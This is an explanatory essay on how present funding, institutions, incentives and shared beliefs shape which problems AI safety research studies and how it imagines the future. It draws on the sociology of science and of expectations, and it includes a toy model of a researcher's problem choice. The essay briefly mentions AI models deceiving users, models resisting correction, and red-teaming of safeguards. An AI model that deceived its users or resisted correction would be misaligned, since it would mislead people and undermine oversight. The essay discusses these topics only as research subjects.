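# How present concerns shape the problems AI safety research selects and the futures it describes

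## What the claim says and what AI safety research is

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of that harm has already happened, but much of it, by researchers' own account, would come years from now from systems that nobody has built. Researchers still have to choose their problems now, with their current employers, grants, tools and worries. Critics inside and outside the field argue that these present conditions shape both what the field studies and how it describes the future.

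A researcher who finished a doctorate in machine learning in 2026 and wants to work on language models could study a model's internals or its effects on the people who use it. The first option is called interpretability, and it tries to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings. If she prefers it, she can apply to Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, whose fellowship pays outside researchers to work on the company's highest-priority safety questions, including interpretability. The University of Chicago's listing, *Anthropic Fellows Program*, describes four months of full-time research with a weekly stipend, a mentor from the company and a computing budget. Fellows work mainly with open-source models and public interfaces, so she would need little that the company keeps private.

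Research on users gets funding too. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offered up to $2 million in *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) and $5 million in *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026). But good mental health research needs large samples, access to patients and safeguards for people at risk. Tech Policy Press' *Beware of OpenAI's Grantwashing on AI Harms* objected that the individual mental health grants were far too small for that. It also complained that OpenAI was withholding what researchers needed most, its records of how people use its products.

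So she may end up working on interpretability without ever having judged it the more important question. But an outside observer couldn't distinguish this from a case in which she had made that judgment years earlier and the fellowship only let her act on it.

### Where the field came from and who works in it

*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) traces AI safety research to fears of a "technological singularity", a point past which machine intelligence would outrun human control, and to the spread of machine learning into critical infrastructure. In 2021 the field still had no independent conference, but it had workshops at the big machine learning meetings, a few dedicated laboratories, and the interest of philanthropies concerned with existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential). Research on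 fairness in machine learning grew up separately, out of data mining, anti-discrimination law and journalism such as ProPublica's investigation of racial inequality in software used in pretrial detention. It is part of what people now call AI ethics research, which studies the social harms of AI systems in use, such as bias and surveillance, and whose researchers and venues are largely separate from those of AI safety.

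The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that most technical safety work today consists of experiments on existing models. Some researchers attack models to see when their safeguards fail, and others test for dangerous capabilities. Many work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the developer then trains the original model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly.

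Another branch, scalable oversight, studies how people could supervise a system that knows more than they do. In one method, called "sandwiching", experimenters pick a task on which the model does better than its supervisor but worse than an expert. The supervisor uses the technique being tested to try to get good behaviour from the model, and the expert grades the result. Researchers hope that a technique that works in this setting will also work where no expert exists. They can therefore study the supervision of future systems by experimenting on present ones, provided that the two are alike in the respects that matter.

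Companies employ many of the people who do this work. Valenzuela and Harding's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) reports a talk by Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the field's culture. She named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as major producers of safety research, alongside nonprofits such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. The nonprofits get their money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. University researchers increasingly collaborate with the companies and nonprofits, and governments have set up their own organizations.

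Nobody has a firm count of the people working in AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that about 600 full-time staff do technical work and 500 work in policy, governance and advocacy. For the technical organisations, its author made an intuitive guess after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and research output. A commenter noted that the estimate of technical researchers in 2016 had risen from under 50 in the post's 2022 edition to over 100 in the new one, and suspected that the current figure was also too low, perhaps by half. The author attributed the increase to added organisations and a simpler growth model.

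### What counts as a present concern, and what it might shape

"Present concerns" can mean at least four things. The most visible are current events and harms, such as a product launch, a scandal, or a run of bad news about teenagers and chatbots. Valenzuela and Harding describe a Stanford workshop where participants remarked that fast progress in AI had shifted attention from distant catastrophes to risks of the next five to ten years.

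Institutions are the existing organisations and venues, and their rules about whom to let in. The British government set up an AI taskforce in 2023. The taskforce appealed for technical experts in its progress report, and the Edinburgh Futures Institute asked whether technical expertise alone would lead to safety. A body staffed by technical experts will tend to take up questions that they can answer. The AI Alignment Forum, which serves the field as a sort of online journal, accepts contributions only from people its moderators judge to be experts.

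Incentives are the rewards a given choice brings within those institutions, in salary, computing power, publications or prize money. They can arise without a funder planning them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that technical work is much easier to do and assess on systems that exist, and this alone rewards some questions over others.

Shared beliefs differ from funding because people who hold them may continue the work after a grant runs out. Ahmed described AI safety as an "epistemic culture" with its own terminology, source texts and knowledge claims. She stressed its ties to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The expectation that far more capable AI will probably arrive within decades motivates the work. It also attracts recruits, especially when AI progresses faster than forecast.

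Any of these might affect problem choice, the decision to work on one question and not another, or the framing of the future, a description of what may come that determines which risks, goals and actors count. Evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the other. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on extinction-level risk, most work relevant to such risk also bears on smaller safety and ethics problems, so its authors are likely to explain it by those nearer uses to be concrete. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe the reverse case, in which two papers have similar experiments but only one presents its contribution in terms of future systems. A funder could therefore change how papers frame their work without changing the experiments.

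### Influence, determination and error

The weakest version of the claim is that present concerns influence the field, so its agenda would have been at least somewhat different under other conditions. Modest evidence would be enough to support this. For example, researchers might say that a job or grant influenced their choice of problems, an agenda might shift soon after an event or a change of funder, or similar researchers with different employers might work on different problems. This version would be true of almost any science, so the size and direction of the influence are more interesting than whether it exists.

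The claim that present concerns determine the field is much stronger than the claim that they shape it. It means that they fix the agenda, and that arguments, experimental results and technical difficulty have no independent effect. To support it, someone would have to predict the agenda from present conditions alone and find hardly anyone who chose differently under the same conditions. A well-funded team that drops a line of work because the experiments failed is a counterexample. A defender can reply that the failure mattered only because the employer rewards success, but a claim defended this way no longer rules anything out.

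Evidence that present concerns shape the field cannot settle whether they lead it into error. A researcher may study deception in models because a company pays her to, and deception may still be the most pressing problem. Research free of such influence could also be wrong. Showing error requires a test that does not depend on where an idea came from. For descriptions of the future, that means scoring forecasts against events or testing whether models behave as the descriptions predict. For problem choice, it means showing that studying some neglected question would have prevented more harm for the same effort. This is harder to show because people disagree about which harms count and how to weigh distant harms against near ones.

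### Why money and topics moving together proves little

When philanthropists and companies spend heavily on a topic and papers on it multiply, the money may have produced the papers, but there are other possible explanations. Researchers may have taken up the topic first and then persuaded the funders. Funders may have picked people who were already working on it, in which case the grants changed how much those people produced but not what they studied. Or a shared belief may explain both the funding and the papers, since donors and researchers who belong to the same movement and read the same texts will tend to agree on priorities even when no money is given.

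OpenAI's call for mental health grant applications drew more than 1,000 entries. This could mean that hundreds of researchers already cared about the question and lacked support, or that they adapted existing projects to fit the call. Evidence that could help distinguish these explanations includes what applicants worked on before the call, and what those who narrowly missed a grant did afterward compared with those who narrowly won one. It would also help to see what happens when a funder suddenly leaves, since research that continues must have some other support.

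### The dispute over the boundary

All of this assumes that one can say which projects belong to the field, and researchers do not agree on that. One prominent complaint that the field is too narrow is *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in July 2023 by Lazar, a philosopher, and Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. Lazar and Nelson (2023) noted that large companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. They judged the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and called for a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people, incentives and power relations around it. Their charge that the field chooses the wrong problems rests on the view that the damage AI systems do depends on who deploys them and who answers for the results. A reader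 who thinks the main danger lies inside the model will not find the charge compelling.

Technical safety research has also provided support for a wider field. At the Stanford workshop, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell presented a result he had proved with Simon Zhuang. Suppose that what a person values, U(x₁, …, xₙ), depends on n features of the world, and that a machine maximises a proxy containing only some of them. Under mild assumptions, continued optimisation eventually makes U arbitrarily low, because the machine lowers the missing features to raise the included ones. If each feature stands for what a different person cares about, anyone left out of the proxy ends up worse off than before. Members of the audience doubted how well this fits real systems, since the conclusion may fail if the features are not independent. The theorem is also about what machines optimise, so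 applying it to who should sit on a research panel requires a further argument.

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini use the term "Safety Conception" for the view that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field often works with narrower ideas of AI safety in practice.

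One tendency is to define AI safety by catastrophic risks from future systems. The Alignment Forum's account of its own purpose does this, as does a 2021 paper by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI that emphasizes "long-term and long-tail risks". The other is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in built systems, estimates how likely they are and manages them. Defining safety research by its engineering methods would exclude philosophical work on human values, proposals to license large models and, oddly, the arguments about superintelligence with which the field began.

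They argue for the broad definition partly on the grounds that language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, because of what was in their training text, and that a boundary between the two hides this common cause. For their practical argument, they compare three imagined research communities and conclude that the one that ranks projects purely by expected harm reduction will reduce harm best. They respond to the worry that catastrophic risks would then lose out by saying that such work would still come first if it deserved to.

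This argument is persuasive within limits, but the comparison is close to true by construction, because a community that always picks the most useful project will beat one that doesn't. Real communities can't directly observe expected harm reduction, and a group that specialises in one kind of risk might do better than a broad one that divides its effort among too many. The broad definition also doesn't cover everything that critics want. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out much work on power and legitimacy, such as Lazar's, because it isn't naturally about reducing harm.

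Others want a narrower definition. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about extinction risk and wants different names for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making bank loans fair. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute preferred that people name the concern they have. Albergotti added that a label that includes content moderation could draw work on bioweapons into partisan fights. He also wrote that for most of a decade "AI safety" had been the colloquial term of a small group worried about catastrophe. Nelson disputed this history, telling him that the foundational work had always used a broad definition and that the British government was the one narrowing it. Each account has some support. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) put existential risk and fairness on a single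 continuum of AI safety, while Dean and colleagues two years later treated them as separate research cultures.

How a review defines AI safety research determines much of what it finds. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, screened about 2,800 candidates and kept 383. The research they kept looks broad and rather ordinary. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the smallest with "undesirable behavior", which includes the question of whether an agent would let people correct it. But the review left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of catastrophic risk happens, and the only preprints it included were those found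 by following citations. The search terms would also miss a paper on bias or privacy that used none of the three safety words.

Someone who started from the Alignment Forum would find a much narrower field, and neither count would be wrong. The complaint that AI safety neglects present harms is nearly true by definition if the field consists of people who work on future catastrophe, but much harder to defend if it includes everyone who tries to make AI less harmful. The choice of definition also affects explanations of why the field studies what it does. Anyone who defines the field as the groups that effective altruists fund, plus the safety teams of a few companies, will find that its topics match its funders' interests, partly because of that definition.

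## Theories of how research problems are chosen and how futures are imagined

Decades before AI safety existed, sociologists were asking why scientists study what they study. They based their explanations on studies of astronomers, chemists and physicists, so if one also fits AI safety, that is not because someone defined the field to suit it.

### What makes a scientist take up a problem

Robert Merton, an American sociologist, tried to measure how far practical needs direct science in *Science, Technology and Society in Seventeenth-Century England* (1938). He went through four years of the Royal Society's minutes and sorted the research projects by their connection to practical needs such as shipping, mining and warfare. About 41 percent had no such connection. Some 30 percent, including attempts to find a ship's longitude, served a practical need directly, and the rest did so indirectly.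 Merton concluded that practical needs had influenced between 30 and 60 percent of the research, depending on whether the indirect cases are counted.

This shows influence rather than determination, and the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because Merton classified what people worked on, not why. An astronomer who tracked the moon may have wanted to help sailors or to understand the moon. Merton knew this, and he also held that many of a science's problems come from the science itself, because each answer raises further questions. Comparing countries would have been a better test. If astronomers in a landlocked country had worked on longitude just as much, shipping could not explain why the English did.

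*Social Order*, a survey of sociological theories, describes Merton's sociology as starting from individuals who choose among alternatives they perceive as socially structured. On this view, society affects which problems an astronomer thinks are open to him and what he expects to get from each, but he makes the choice himself.

In 1978, Harriet Zuckerman and Thomas Gieryn, both students of Merton's, looked more closely at how scientists choose problems. In *Theory Choice and Problem Choice in Science*, Zuckerman complained that scholars had paid far more attention to how scientists choose between theories than to how they choose questions. She emphasised scientists' judgements of whether a problem is important and whether they can solve it with the means available. These judgements often conflict, since many important problems remain open because nobody can solve them yet.

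Gieryn's *Problem Retention and Problem Change in Science* dealt with whether scientists keep or change their problems after choosing them. Scientists commonly work on several problems at once and can add a new one without giving up the old ones. They have also spent years building skills, instruments and reputations that lose value if they leave their old problems. This suggests that a field's agenda changes mainly when newcomers arrive and when existing researchers add to what they already do. It would be hard to explain a sudden mass departure of senior researchers from their old problems this way. Counts of papers on a fashionable topic can also mislead, because they show that people took up the topic but not whether they gave anything up.

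In *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984), Richard Whitley argued that scientists work for a reputation among their colleagues, but that fields differ in how much their members depend on one another. A researcher may need her colleagues' results and methods for her own work to count as competent, and she may also need to persuade them that her problem matters. Both kinds of dependence are stronger when a few people control the equipment, jobs and journals, and weaker when a researcher who fails to please one audience can find another. Particle physicists share a few enormous machines, so they have to agree on priorities, while researchers who study management can follow their own interests with little coordination.

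AI safety contains both situations. Researchers who need an unreleased model or a lot of computing power depend on the few companies that have them, while those who work with open models or on philosophical arguments do not. If Whitley is right, the researchers who depend on the companies should choose more similar problems and follow the companies' priorities more closely. If both groups chose equally varied problems, that would be evidence against his theory, at least in this field.

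### A toy model of the choice

According to these accounts, researchers respond to a problem's career rewards, the resources it requires, the tools available for it, and their colleagues' opinion of its importance. A small model shows how these influences can lead a researcher away from the most useful project without anyone intending it.

Suppose the new graduate who was choosing between a model's internals and its users has one project of each kind in mind. Let p be the chance that a project succeeds, r the career reward if it does, and c the money, time and trouble it takes her. She picks the project with the higher p × r − c. Society gains s if the project succeeds, so the project's expected value to society is p × s. The numbers in the table are invented, and all the amounts are in the same arbitrary unit.

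| Project | p | r | c | Her score, p × r − c | s | Value to society, p × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.8 | 50 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 32 |
| User study | 0.4 | 100 | 25 | 15 | 150 | 60 |

She picks interpretability, 30 to 15, although society would gain almost twice as much from the user study before costs. After costs, the user study is still better for society, 35 to 22. Nobody has told her what to study, and she has made no mistake about either project. The example doesn't show which kind of research is worth more in reality, since swapping the labels wouldn't change the arithmetic.

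If a funder offers 20 towards the user study, its cost to her falls from 25 to 5, her score for it rises to 35, and she switches. Any grant above 15 would have been enough. She hasn't changed her mind about anything, since p, r and s are the same as before. A prize that raised r from 100 to more than 137.5 would also have made her switch. It would cost the funder the same 15 on average, since she wins only 40 percent of the time, but a researcher who dislikes risk would prefer the grant. Measuring how strongly scientists respond to grants in practice requires funding records.

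If somebody releases free software that raises the chance of success in interpretability from 0.8 to 0.9, her score for it rises to 35, which offsets the grant and makes the two projects level again. If early experiments instead go badly and the chance of success falls to 0.4, interpretability scores only 10 and she moves to the user study even without the grant. In this model, incentives strongly influence her choice but don't determine it, because it also depends on what she learns about the problem.

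The researcher's reward, r, depends partly on how important her colleagues judge a problem to be, since they hand out much of that reward. She may also care about society's gain, s, for its own sake. If she gives that gain a weight w, she maximises p × (r + w × s) − c. Interpretability then scores 30 + 32w and the user study scores 15 + 60w, so she prefers the user study once w is above about 0.54. She would therefore choose it without a grant if she cared a little more than half as much about the benefit to society as about her career.

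She still has to estimate s, and she will probably take much of her estimate from the people around her. If they convince her that a successful user study would be worth 80 rather than 150, its score becomes 15 + 32w, which is below 30 + 32w however much she cares. This case is the hardest to detect from the outside because she is sincere and no funder has swayed her.

The model is limited because few people calculate like this and a researcher's reward depends on what others are doing. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher showed that a community in which everybody pursues the most promising approach can do worse than one whose members want credit, because they will leave a crowded approach for one where they are more likely to be first. So a researcher who passes over the project with the highest p × s may be helping the community. The model also explains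 nothing if r is inferred from the researcher's choice, so a test has to measure rewards and costs before the choice is made.

### Research that nobody does

Research won't get done if everyone who could do it would gain little and give up a lot by doing it, however valuable the research would be. The sociologist David Hess called this "undone science". *Undone Science* (Scott Frickel, Hess and colleagues, 2010) applies the term to research that goes unfunded or ignored although social movements or civic groups think it worth doing. In one of its cases, people living near refineries and chemical plants in the United States took short air samples with cheap devices, usually when the pollution seemed worst. The official standards mostly applied to averages over long periods, so regulators could disregard the residents' data.

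The concept is more useful than a general complaint about neglect because it identifies a cause. Industry and government had the instruments, the laboratories and the authority to decide what counted as a measurement, but their measurements didn't answer the residents' question. The complaint in Tech Policy Press that OpenAI kept its usage records from mental health researchers is similar, because outsiders can't do certain studies without data that only the company holds.

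However, much research is never attempted because it would fail, and the term "undone science" shouldn't cover it. One test could be to provide the money and data and see whether competent people take up the question and get results. If they still can't get results, the problem itself was the obstacle. If they can, the earlier neglect needs another explanation, and incentives are the obvious candidate.

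Both sides of the dispute over what counts as AI safety can use this idea. For years, a small group outside the universities thought extinction risk was important, but few academics studied it. Critics now say much the same about harms to the people who use AI systems today. The idea doesn't help decide between them. A movement can want a question studied even if the answer would do no good, so each side would still have to show that answering its question would be useful.

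### Promises that turn into requirements

Someone who studies systems that nobody has built needs a description of the future to judge what the answer is worth. In the toy model s was given, but people in AI safety have to argue for it based on how they imagine advanced AI.

The sociology of expectations studies pictures of the future without first asking whether they are right. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) proposed that sociologists study how people use talk of the future to raise money and coordinate their work in the present, rather than try to predict the future themselves. They considered such talk especially important for technologies that have yet to prove useful, because investors have little else to go on. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), the standard summary of the approach, treats an expectation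 as a representation, made in the present, of what a technology will be and do.

The best-known mechanism in this literature comes from *Promising technology* (1993), by the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente. He studied a research project at the chemical company Akzo, the rise of membrane technology and the international race for high-definition television. His central claim is that promises turn into requirements. Somebody says that a technology could do something valuable, others find this plausible, and it goes on the agenda of a company or a ministry. People then have to justify not pursuing it, particularly if their competitors might. Managers and funders break the promise down into things that a project must deliver, and the project receives money and some protection from critics while the work continues. At Akzo, expectations both shaped the research agenda and protected the project.

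Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe this as a cycle. A vague promise leads to initial requirements and a funded project, and the project's results allow a more specific promise, which starts the next round. The gap between what people promised and what they are doing may narrow with each round, but it doesn't always.

To take a hypothetical example from AI safety, a researcher suggests that interpretability tools could one day reveal when a model is deceiving its users. A company repeats the suggestion in its safety plan, and a regulator asks the company what its tools have revealed. A new employee who wonders whether such tools are possible then finds that her job is to deliver them. No one has lied or given an order, but the possibility of failure has dropped out of the discussion.

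The way a future is framed could affect who gets to choose the research problems. Borup and Konrad observe that visions of a technology usually include a script for how its developers and users will behave. If a scenario has a few companies building very powerful AI and technical experts making it safe, everyone else has little to do in it. People who accept the scenario will then see less reason to include others in choosing the problems.

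Most of the cases behind this theory concern hopes, whereas AI safety starts from a fear. Borup and Konrad thought positive expectations were more common in most fields, but allowed that negative ones might dominate in some for a time. A warning could become a requirement much as a promise does, because once people accept that a danger is plausible, they have to justify not preparing for it. This extension of the theory is reasonable, but cases about technologies such as membranes and television sets can't confirm it.

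A promise can dominate policy discussion and still produce little concrete work. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* looked at two fields in which nanotechnology offered a broad promise, electronics made from organic materials and drug delivery. Policymakers found the promise compelling, but it was so open-ended that nobody could say what customers would eventually want, and each company waited for the others to move.

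Borup and Konrad describe cycles of hype and disappointment in which expectations suddenly lose their power to coordinate people, and sometimes regain it later. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars who have studied such dynamics since 2002, notes in *About the network* that early hype often turns out to be vastly out of proportion to the results.

The theory that promises shape research risks fitting any outcome. If a promise leads to research, the theory can explain this by saying it became a requirement, and if it doesn't, by saying the field is in a waiting game or a slump. To be worth testing, the theory has to predict which promises will lead to research. The nanotechnology cases suggest that specific promises will and open-ended ones won't. A fair test would also need to include forgotten promises, because sociologists tend to study fields that became prominent.

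### Statements that change what they describe

A stronger claim is that describing a future can change it. Scholars call this performativity. *The consequences of our expectations* (Carrigan, 2019) lists the effects that the sociologist Jens Beckert attributes to imagined futures. They give people a common focus and influence events by affecting how people act. They can also stimulate innovation, because they are not limited by present reality, and they motivate decisions about who gets resources.

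Merton described the simplest version of performativity in 1948 as the "self-fulfilling prophecy". Depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail, rush to withdraw their money, and make it fail. Donald MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) has a better-documented case from finance, a formula for pricing stock options that economists published in 1973. Option prices in Chicago at first differed widely from the formula's, came close to them as traders began to use it, and moved away again after the crash of 1987. The case is persuasive because MacKenzie could compare prices before and after people adopted the formula. If prices had matched it from the start, the match would have shown only that the formula described them well.

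Warnings can also defeat themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people take more precautions the more worried they are, so publishing a probability q for some disaster changes its actual probability to 0.5 − 0.4q. If nobody publishes anything, the chance is 50 percent. A forecaster who announces 50 percent lowers it to 30 percent, which makes the forecast wrong. To be accurate, the forecaster must account for the forecast's own effect by solving q = 0.5 − 0.4q, which gives about 36 percent.

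Predictions can affect whether the events they describe happen, which makes it harder to show that present concerns lead a field into error. If researchers warn of a disaster that then doesn't happen, they may have been mistaken or they may have prevented it, and we can't tell which from the outcome alone. If AI companies race because everyone expects a race, those who predicted one will look perceptive even though their prediction helped cause it. Experiments can sometimes separate the effect of a description from its accuracy by comparing people or models exposed to it with others that were not.

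### What a description of the future is made of

In *The Hermeneutic Side of Responsible Research and Innovation* (2014) and related work, the philosopher Armin Grunwald argues that because nobody can observe the future, people build every picture of a future technology from what they have now. They use solid knowledge, but also trends they expect to continue, conditions they assume won't change, guesses that fill the gaps, and views about what is desirable. For example, a prediction that AI will do most office work by 2040 might combine measurements of recent progress with an assumption that the progress will continue, a guess about labour law, and an opinion about which parts of office work matter.

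Grunwald concludes that we learn from pictures of the future mainly what their creators know, want and fear in the present. He recommends breaking these pictures into their components to see which ones most influence the result. Two forecasts of AI's effects may differ because one group has better data or because the groups value different things, and people who don't separate these reasons may argue about the wrong one.

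Descriptions of the future can be informative about it even though they are made in the present. Astronomers, for example, predict eclipses accurately using only present knowledge. Grunwald accepts ordinary forecasts where knowledge is good and a range of scenarios where it is patchy. He reads descriptions of the future as evidence about the people who produced them only when the descriptions differ too much for either approach to work. A claim about advanced AI is therefore more informative about the future the more it rests on knowledge, and the extent to which claims do so can vary within a single document.

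If he is right, descriptions of AI's future should vary with their writers' values and circumstances, and should change when those change even if the evidence hasn't. Old forecasts should also look dated in ways that reflect the worries of their time. Two findings would count against his view, at least where he thinks only the interpretive reading works. Groups with different employers, politics and training might independently arrive at the same detailed picture, which would be much stronger evidence than agreement among people who read the same books. Forecasts about such remote matters might also regularly come true.

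### The "if" that disappears

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science, made a harsher criticism. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) argued that much of the writing at the time on the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement relied on a trick with conditional sentences. A writer begins with an "if" about something that may never be possible, and follows it with a "then" describing a consequence that needs attention now. By the end of the sentence, the writer has dropped the condition, and an improbable future looks inevitable.

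Nordmann's most extreme example concerns immortality. It is legitimate to say that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts today that the research will work is already complicit in murder. Nordmann doesn't show that anybody drew this conclusion, although he quotes the longevity advocate Aubrey de Grey as seeing no difference between saving lives with medicine and saving them by defeating ageing.

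He also found the trick in how people used trends. A workshop on brain–computer interfaces had noted that paralysed patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute a few years later. According to its draft minutes, such devices might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann suspected the influence of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He accepted that the law had been self-fulfilling in the computer industry, which used it as a roadmap, but denied that it applied to all technology.

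Nordmann's suspicion was justified, because the figures don't support any particular date. If the speed had kept rising by the same amount each year, patients would have managed about 22 letters a minute in 2020. If it had kept multiplying by the same factor, they would have passed ordinary speech around 2013. The actual results fell between the two, with two American teams reporting implants in 2023 that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, very roughly half the speed of conversation. So the prediction that Nordmann mocked was too optimistic but not absurd. He also denied that any trend of the time led from controlling a device by concentration to communicating thoughts themselves. That doubt has held up better, because the implants decode signals for moving the muscles of speech rather than thoughts.

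Nordmann had three objections to this style of argument. It presents credulity as foresight. It uses up scarce ethical attention on futures that may never come, while changes already under way go unexamined. And when it concerns improved human beings, it makes no sense, because nobody can imagine being something other than human. This last objection doesn't apply well to AI safety, because people can understand a warning that machines might kill them without imagining a better kind of person.

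Nordmann discussed AI directly when he criticized the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI made a big assumption that could well be false, so it was important to consider the alternative. Nordmann accused him of reasoning from a lack of certainty to equal probability. The charge about equal probability was unfair, since one can think a possibility worth considering without giving it even odds. Bostrom's claim also looks stronger now than Nordmann's reply, because few informed people would still call human-level AI by 2050 incredible. But Nordmann was right that being unable to rule something out doesn't establish how much attention it deserves.

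Global warming was his example of how to do this properly. People first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthroughs. They then asked what could slow or stop it, instead of spending their time on the ethics of living under water. Some AI safety research does well by this standard. For example, testing whether current models have dangerous abilities addresses the "if". An essay on what humans would owe a superintelligence that already ruled them would skip that step and go straight to the "then".

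Nordmann also thought that reasonable extrapolations could be recognised by whether they support research that somebody is paying for today. By this test, speculation about human-level AI now counts as reasonable, because OpenAI and other companies spend heavily on trying to build it. This is awkward for Nordmann because, if van Lente is right that promises help to bring in money, a speculative promise that attracts enough funding would pass the test.

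The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to him in 2008 that if ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, scientists would have to proceed without ethical guidance, and some of the most important ethical projects would be impossible. In her view, ethicists, scientists and everyone else should concentrate on whatever does most to bring about what is valuable, not on whether a scenario is speculative. Sometimes that means preparing for unlikely events. This is cost-benefit reasoning. To take invented numbers, a 1 percent chance of a harm of size 1,000 has an expected harm of 10, while a 50 percent chance of a harm of size 10 has an expected harm of 5. A rule that admits only likely or "credible" threats would ignore the first, even though its expected harm is greater.

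Roache is right that a scenario shouldn't be dismissed just because it is unlikely, but her answer works less well when nobody knows the probability. A 1 percent chance of disaster is very different from a 0.001 percent chance, yet people may have no good way to tell them apart for a technology that doesn't exist yet. If the imagined harm is large enough, almost any invented probability will put it ahead of other problems. Nordmann's point about scarce attention also fits within Roache's framework, because what matters is how much good an extra hour of thought would do. An hour spent on a remote danger may achieve nothing if the relevant facts won't be available for thirty years.

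Much of their disagreement is about whether early work helps. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* argues that it can, because speculation identifies research questions and prepares concepts before a technology becomes imminent. Others accept speculation only under certain conditions. *From Nano to Quantum* recounts how Nordmann and the science scholar Arie Rip later called for a "reality check", in which people examine how credible a promise is before they debate its ethics. Grunwald agreed that speculation has a place, provided that the people speculating make clear what kind of knowledge they are relying on. But he regarded thinking about such futures as exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics, which meant that it could clarify people's hopes and fears but wasn't a basis for telling anyone what to do now.

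Nordmann's complaint about wasted attention also depends on his unproven assumption that people who spend time on remote futures would otherwise have spent it on present problems. Some of them might have worked on neither, and an alarming forecast could bring new people and money to both. If interest in distant dangers increased work on present ones, he would have to give up this objection, though not his objection to the missing "if".

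## What observation, surveys and interviews show about AI safety researchers

Since 2022, several groups have observed how the AI safety research community works or asked its researchers what they want to study and what obstacles they face.

### How the community passes on its priorities

The main observational study is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, who were colleagues at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. According to CITP's notice for a talk by Ahmed, the study argues that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one epistemic community, a network of people who share values and ways of producing and judging knowledge. In this account, the activities that bring people into the community also produce its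 knowledge, so recruitment and research reinforce each other. For example, a forum post about deceptive models can be both research and a student's reason for joining.

The related idea of an epistemic culture comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who compared particle physicists with molecular biologists in *Epistemic Cultures* (1999). The physicists spent much of their effort understanding their detector and its errors. The biologists tended to vary the procedure and try again when an experiment failed. Both groups did good science, but they had different habits for deciding when they knew something. Researchers can apply the idea to AI safety by studying what people in the field accept as a good reason to think a problem matters.

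On the philosophy podcast Overthink (*AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*), Ahmed said that the team started with the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropy of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire whose exchange collapsed in 2022. They looked at who did the work, what those people had read and where they found jobs. She explained her motive on another podcast, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). As a graduate student at Berkeley, she had often met people with these ideas. They were close-knit but on the margins, and she wanted to see how sudden wealth would change them.

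The team started from a funder, so the community may look more united than the field is. The team also chose not to examine AI ethics researchers in depth, so it has no other field to compare with AI safety. Researchers in every science have favourite books and places to look for jobs, and only a comparison could show that AI safety depends on them more than other fields do.

The team studied four places where the community passes on its ideas. One is career advice and web forums. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, lists jobs by cause and judges causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Ahmed recalled that when the team began, 80,000 Hours argued that AI safety was important and solvable but that hardly anybody worked on it, because everybody was working on ethics instead.

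Anyone could apply these criteria and reach a different answer from the site's, but the site publishes its own estimates alongside the job vacancies. Neglectedness also makes the choice of problem depend on present conditions, because it is measured by how many people are working on a problem now. Ahmed argued that AI safety is no longer neglected, given the funding it has received. If so, someone who applies the framework consistently should lower its priority, unless she thinks the danger has grown or the new funding is still small relative to the danger.

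People post research on the forums without peer review, and others quickly build on it. Many forum users have read the same few books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and those of William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. Newcomers who have read them can join a discussion at once, whereas someone from labour law would first have to explain why her question belongs there.

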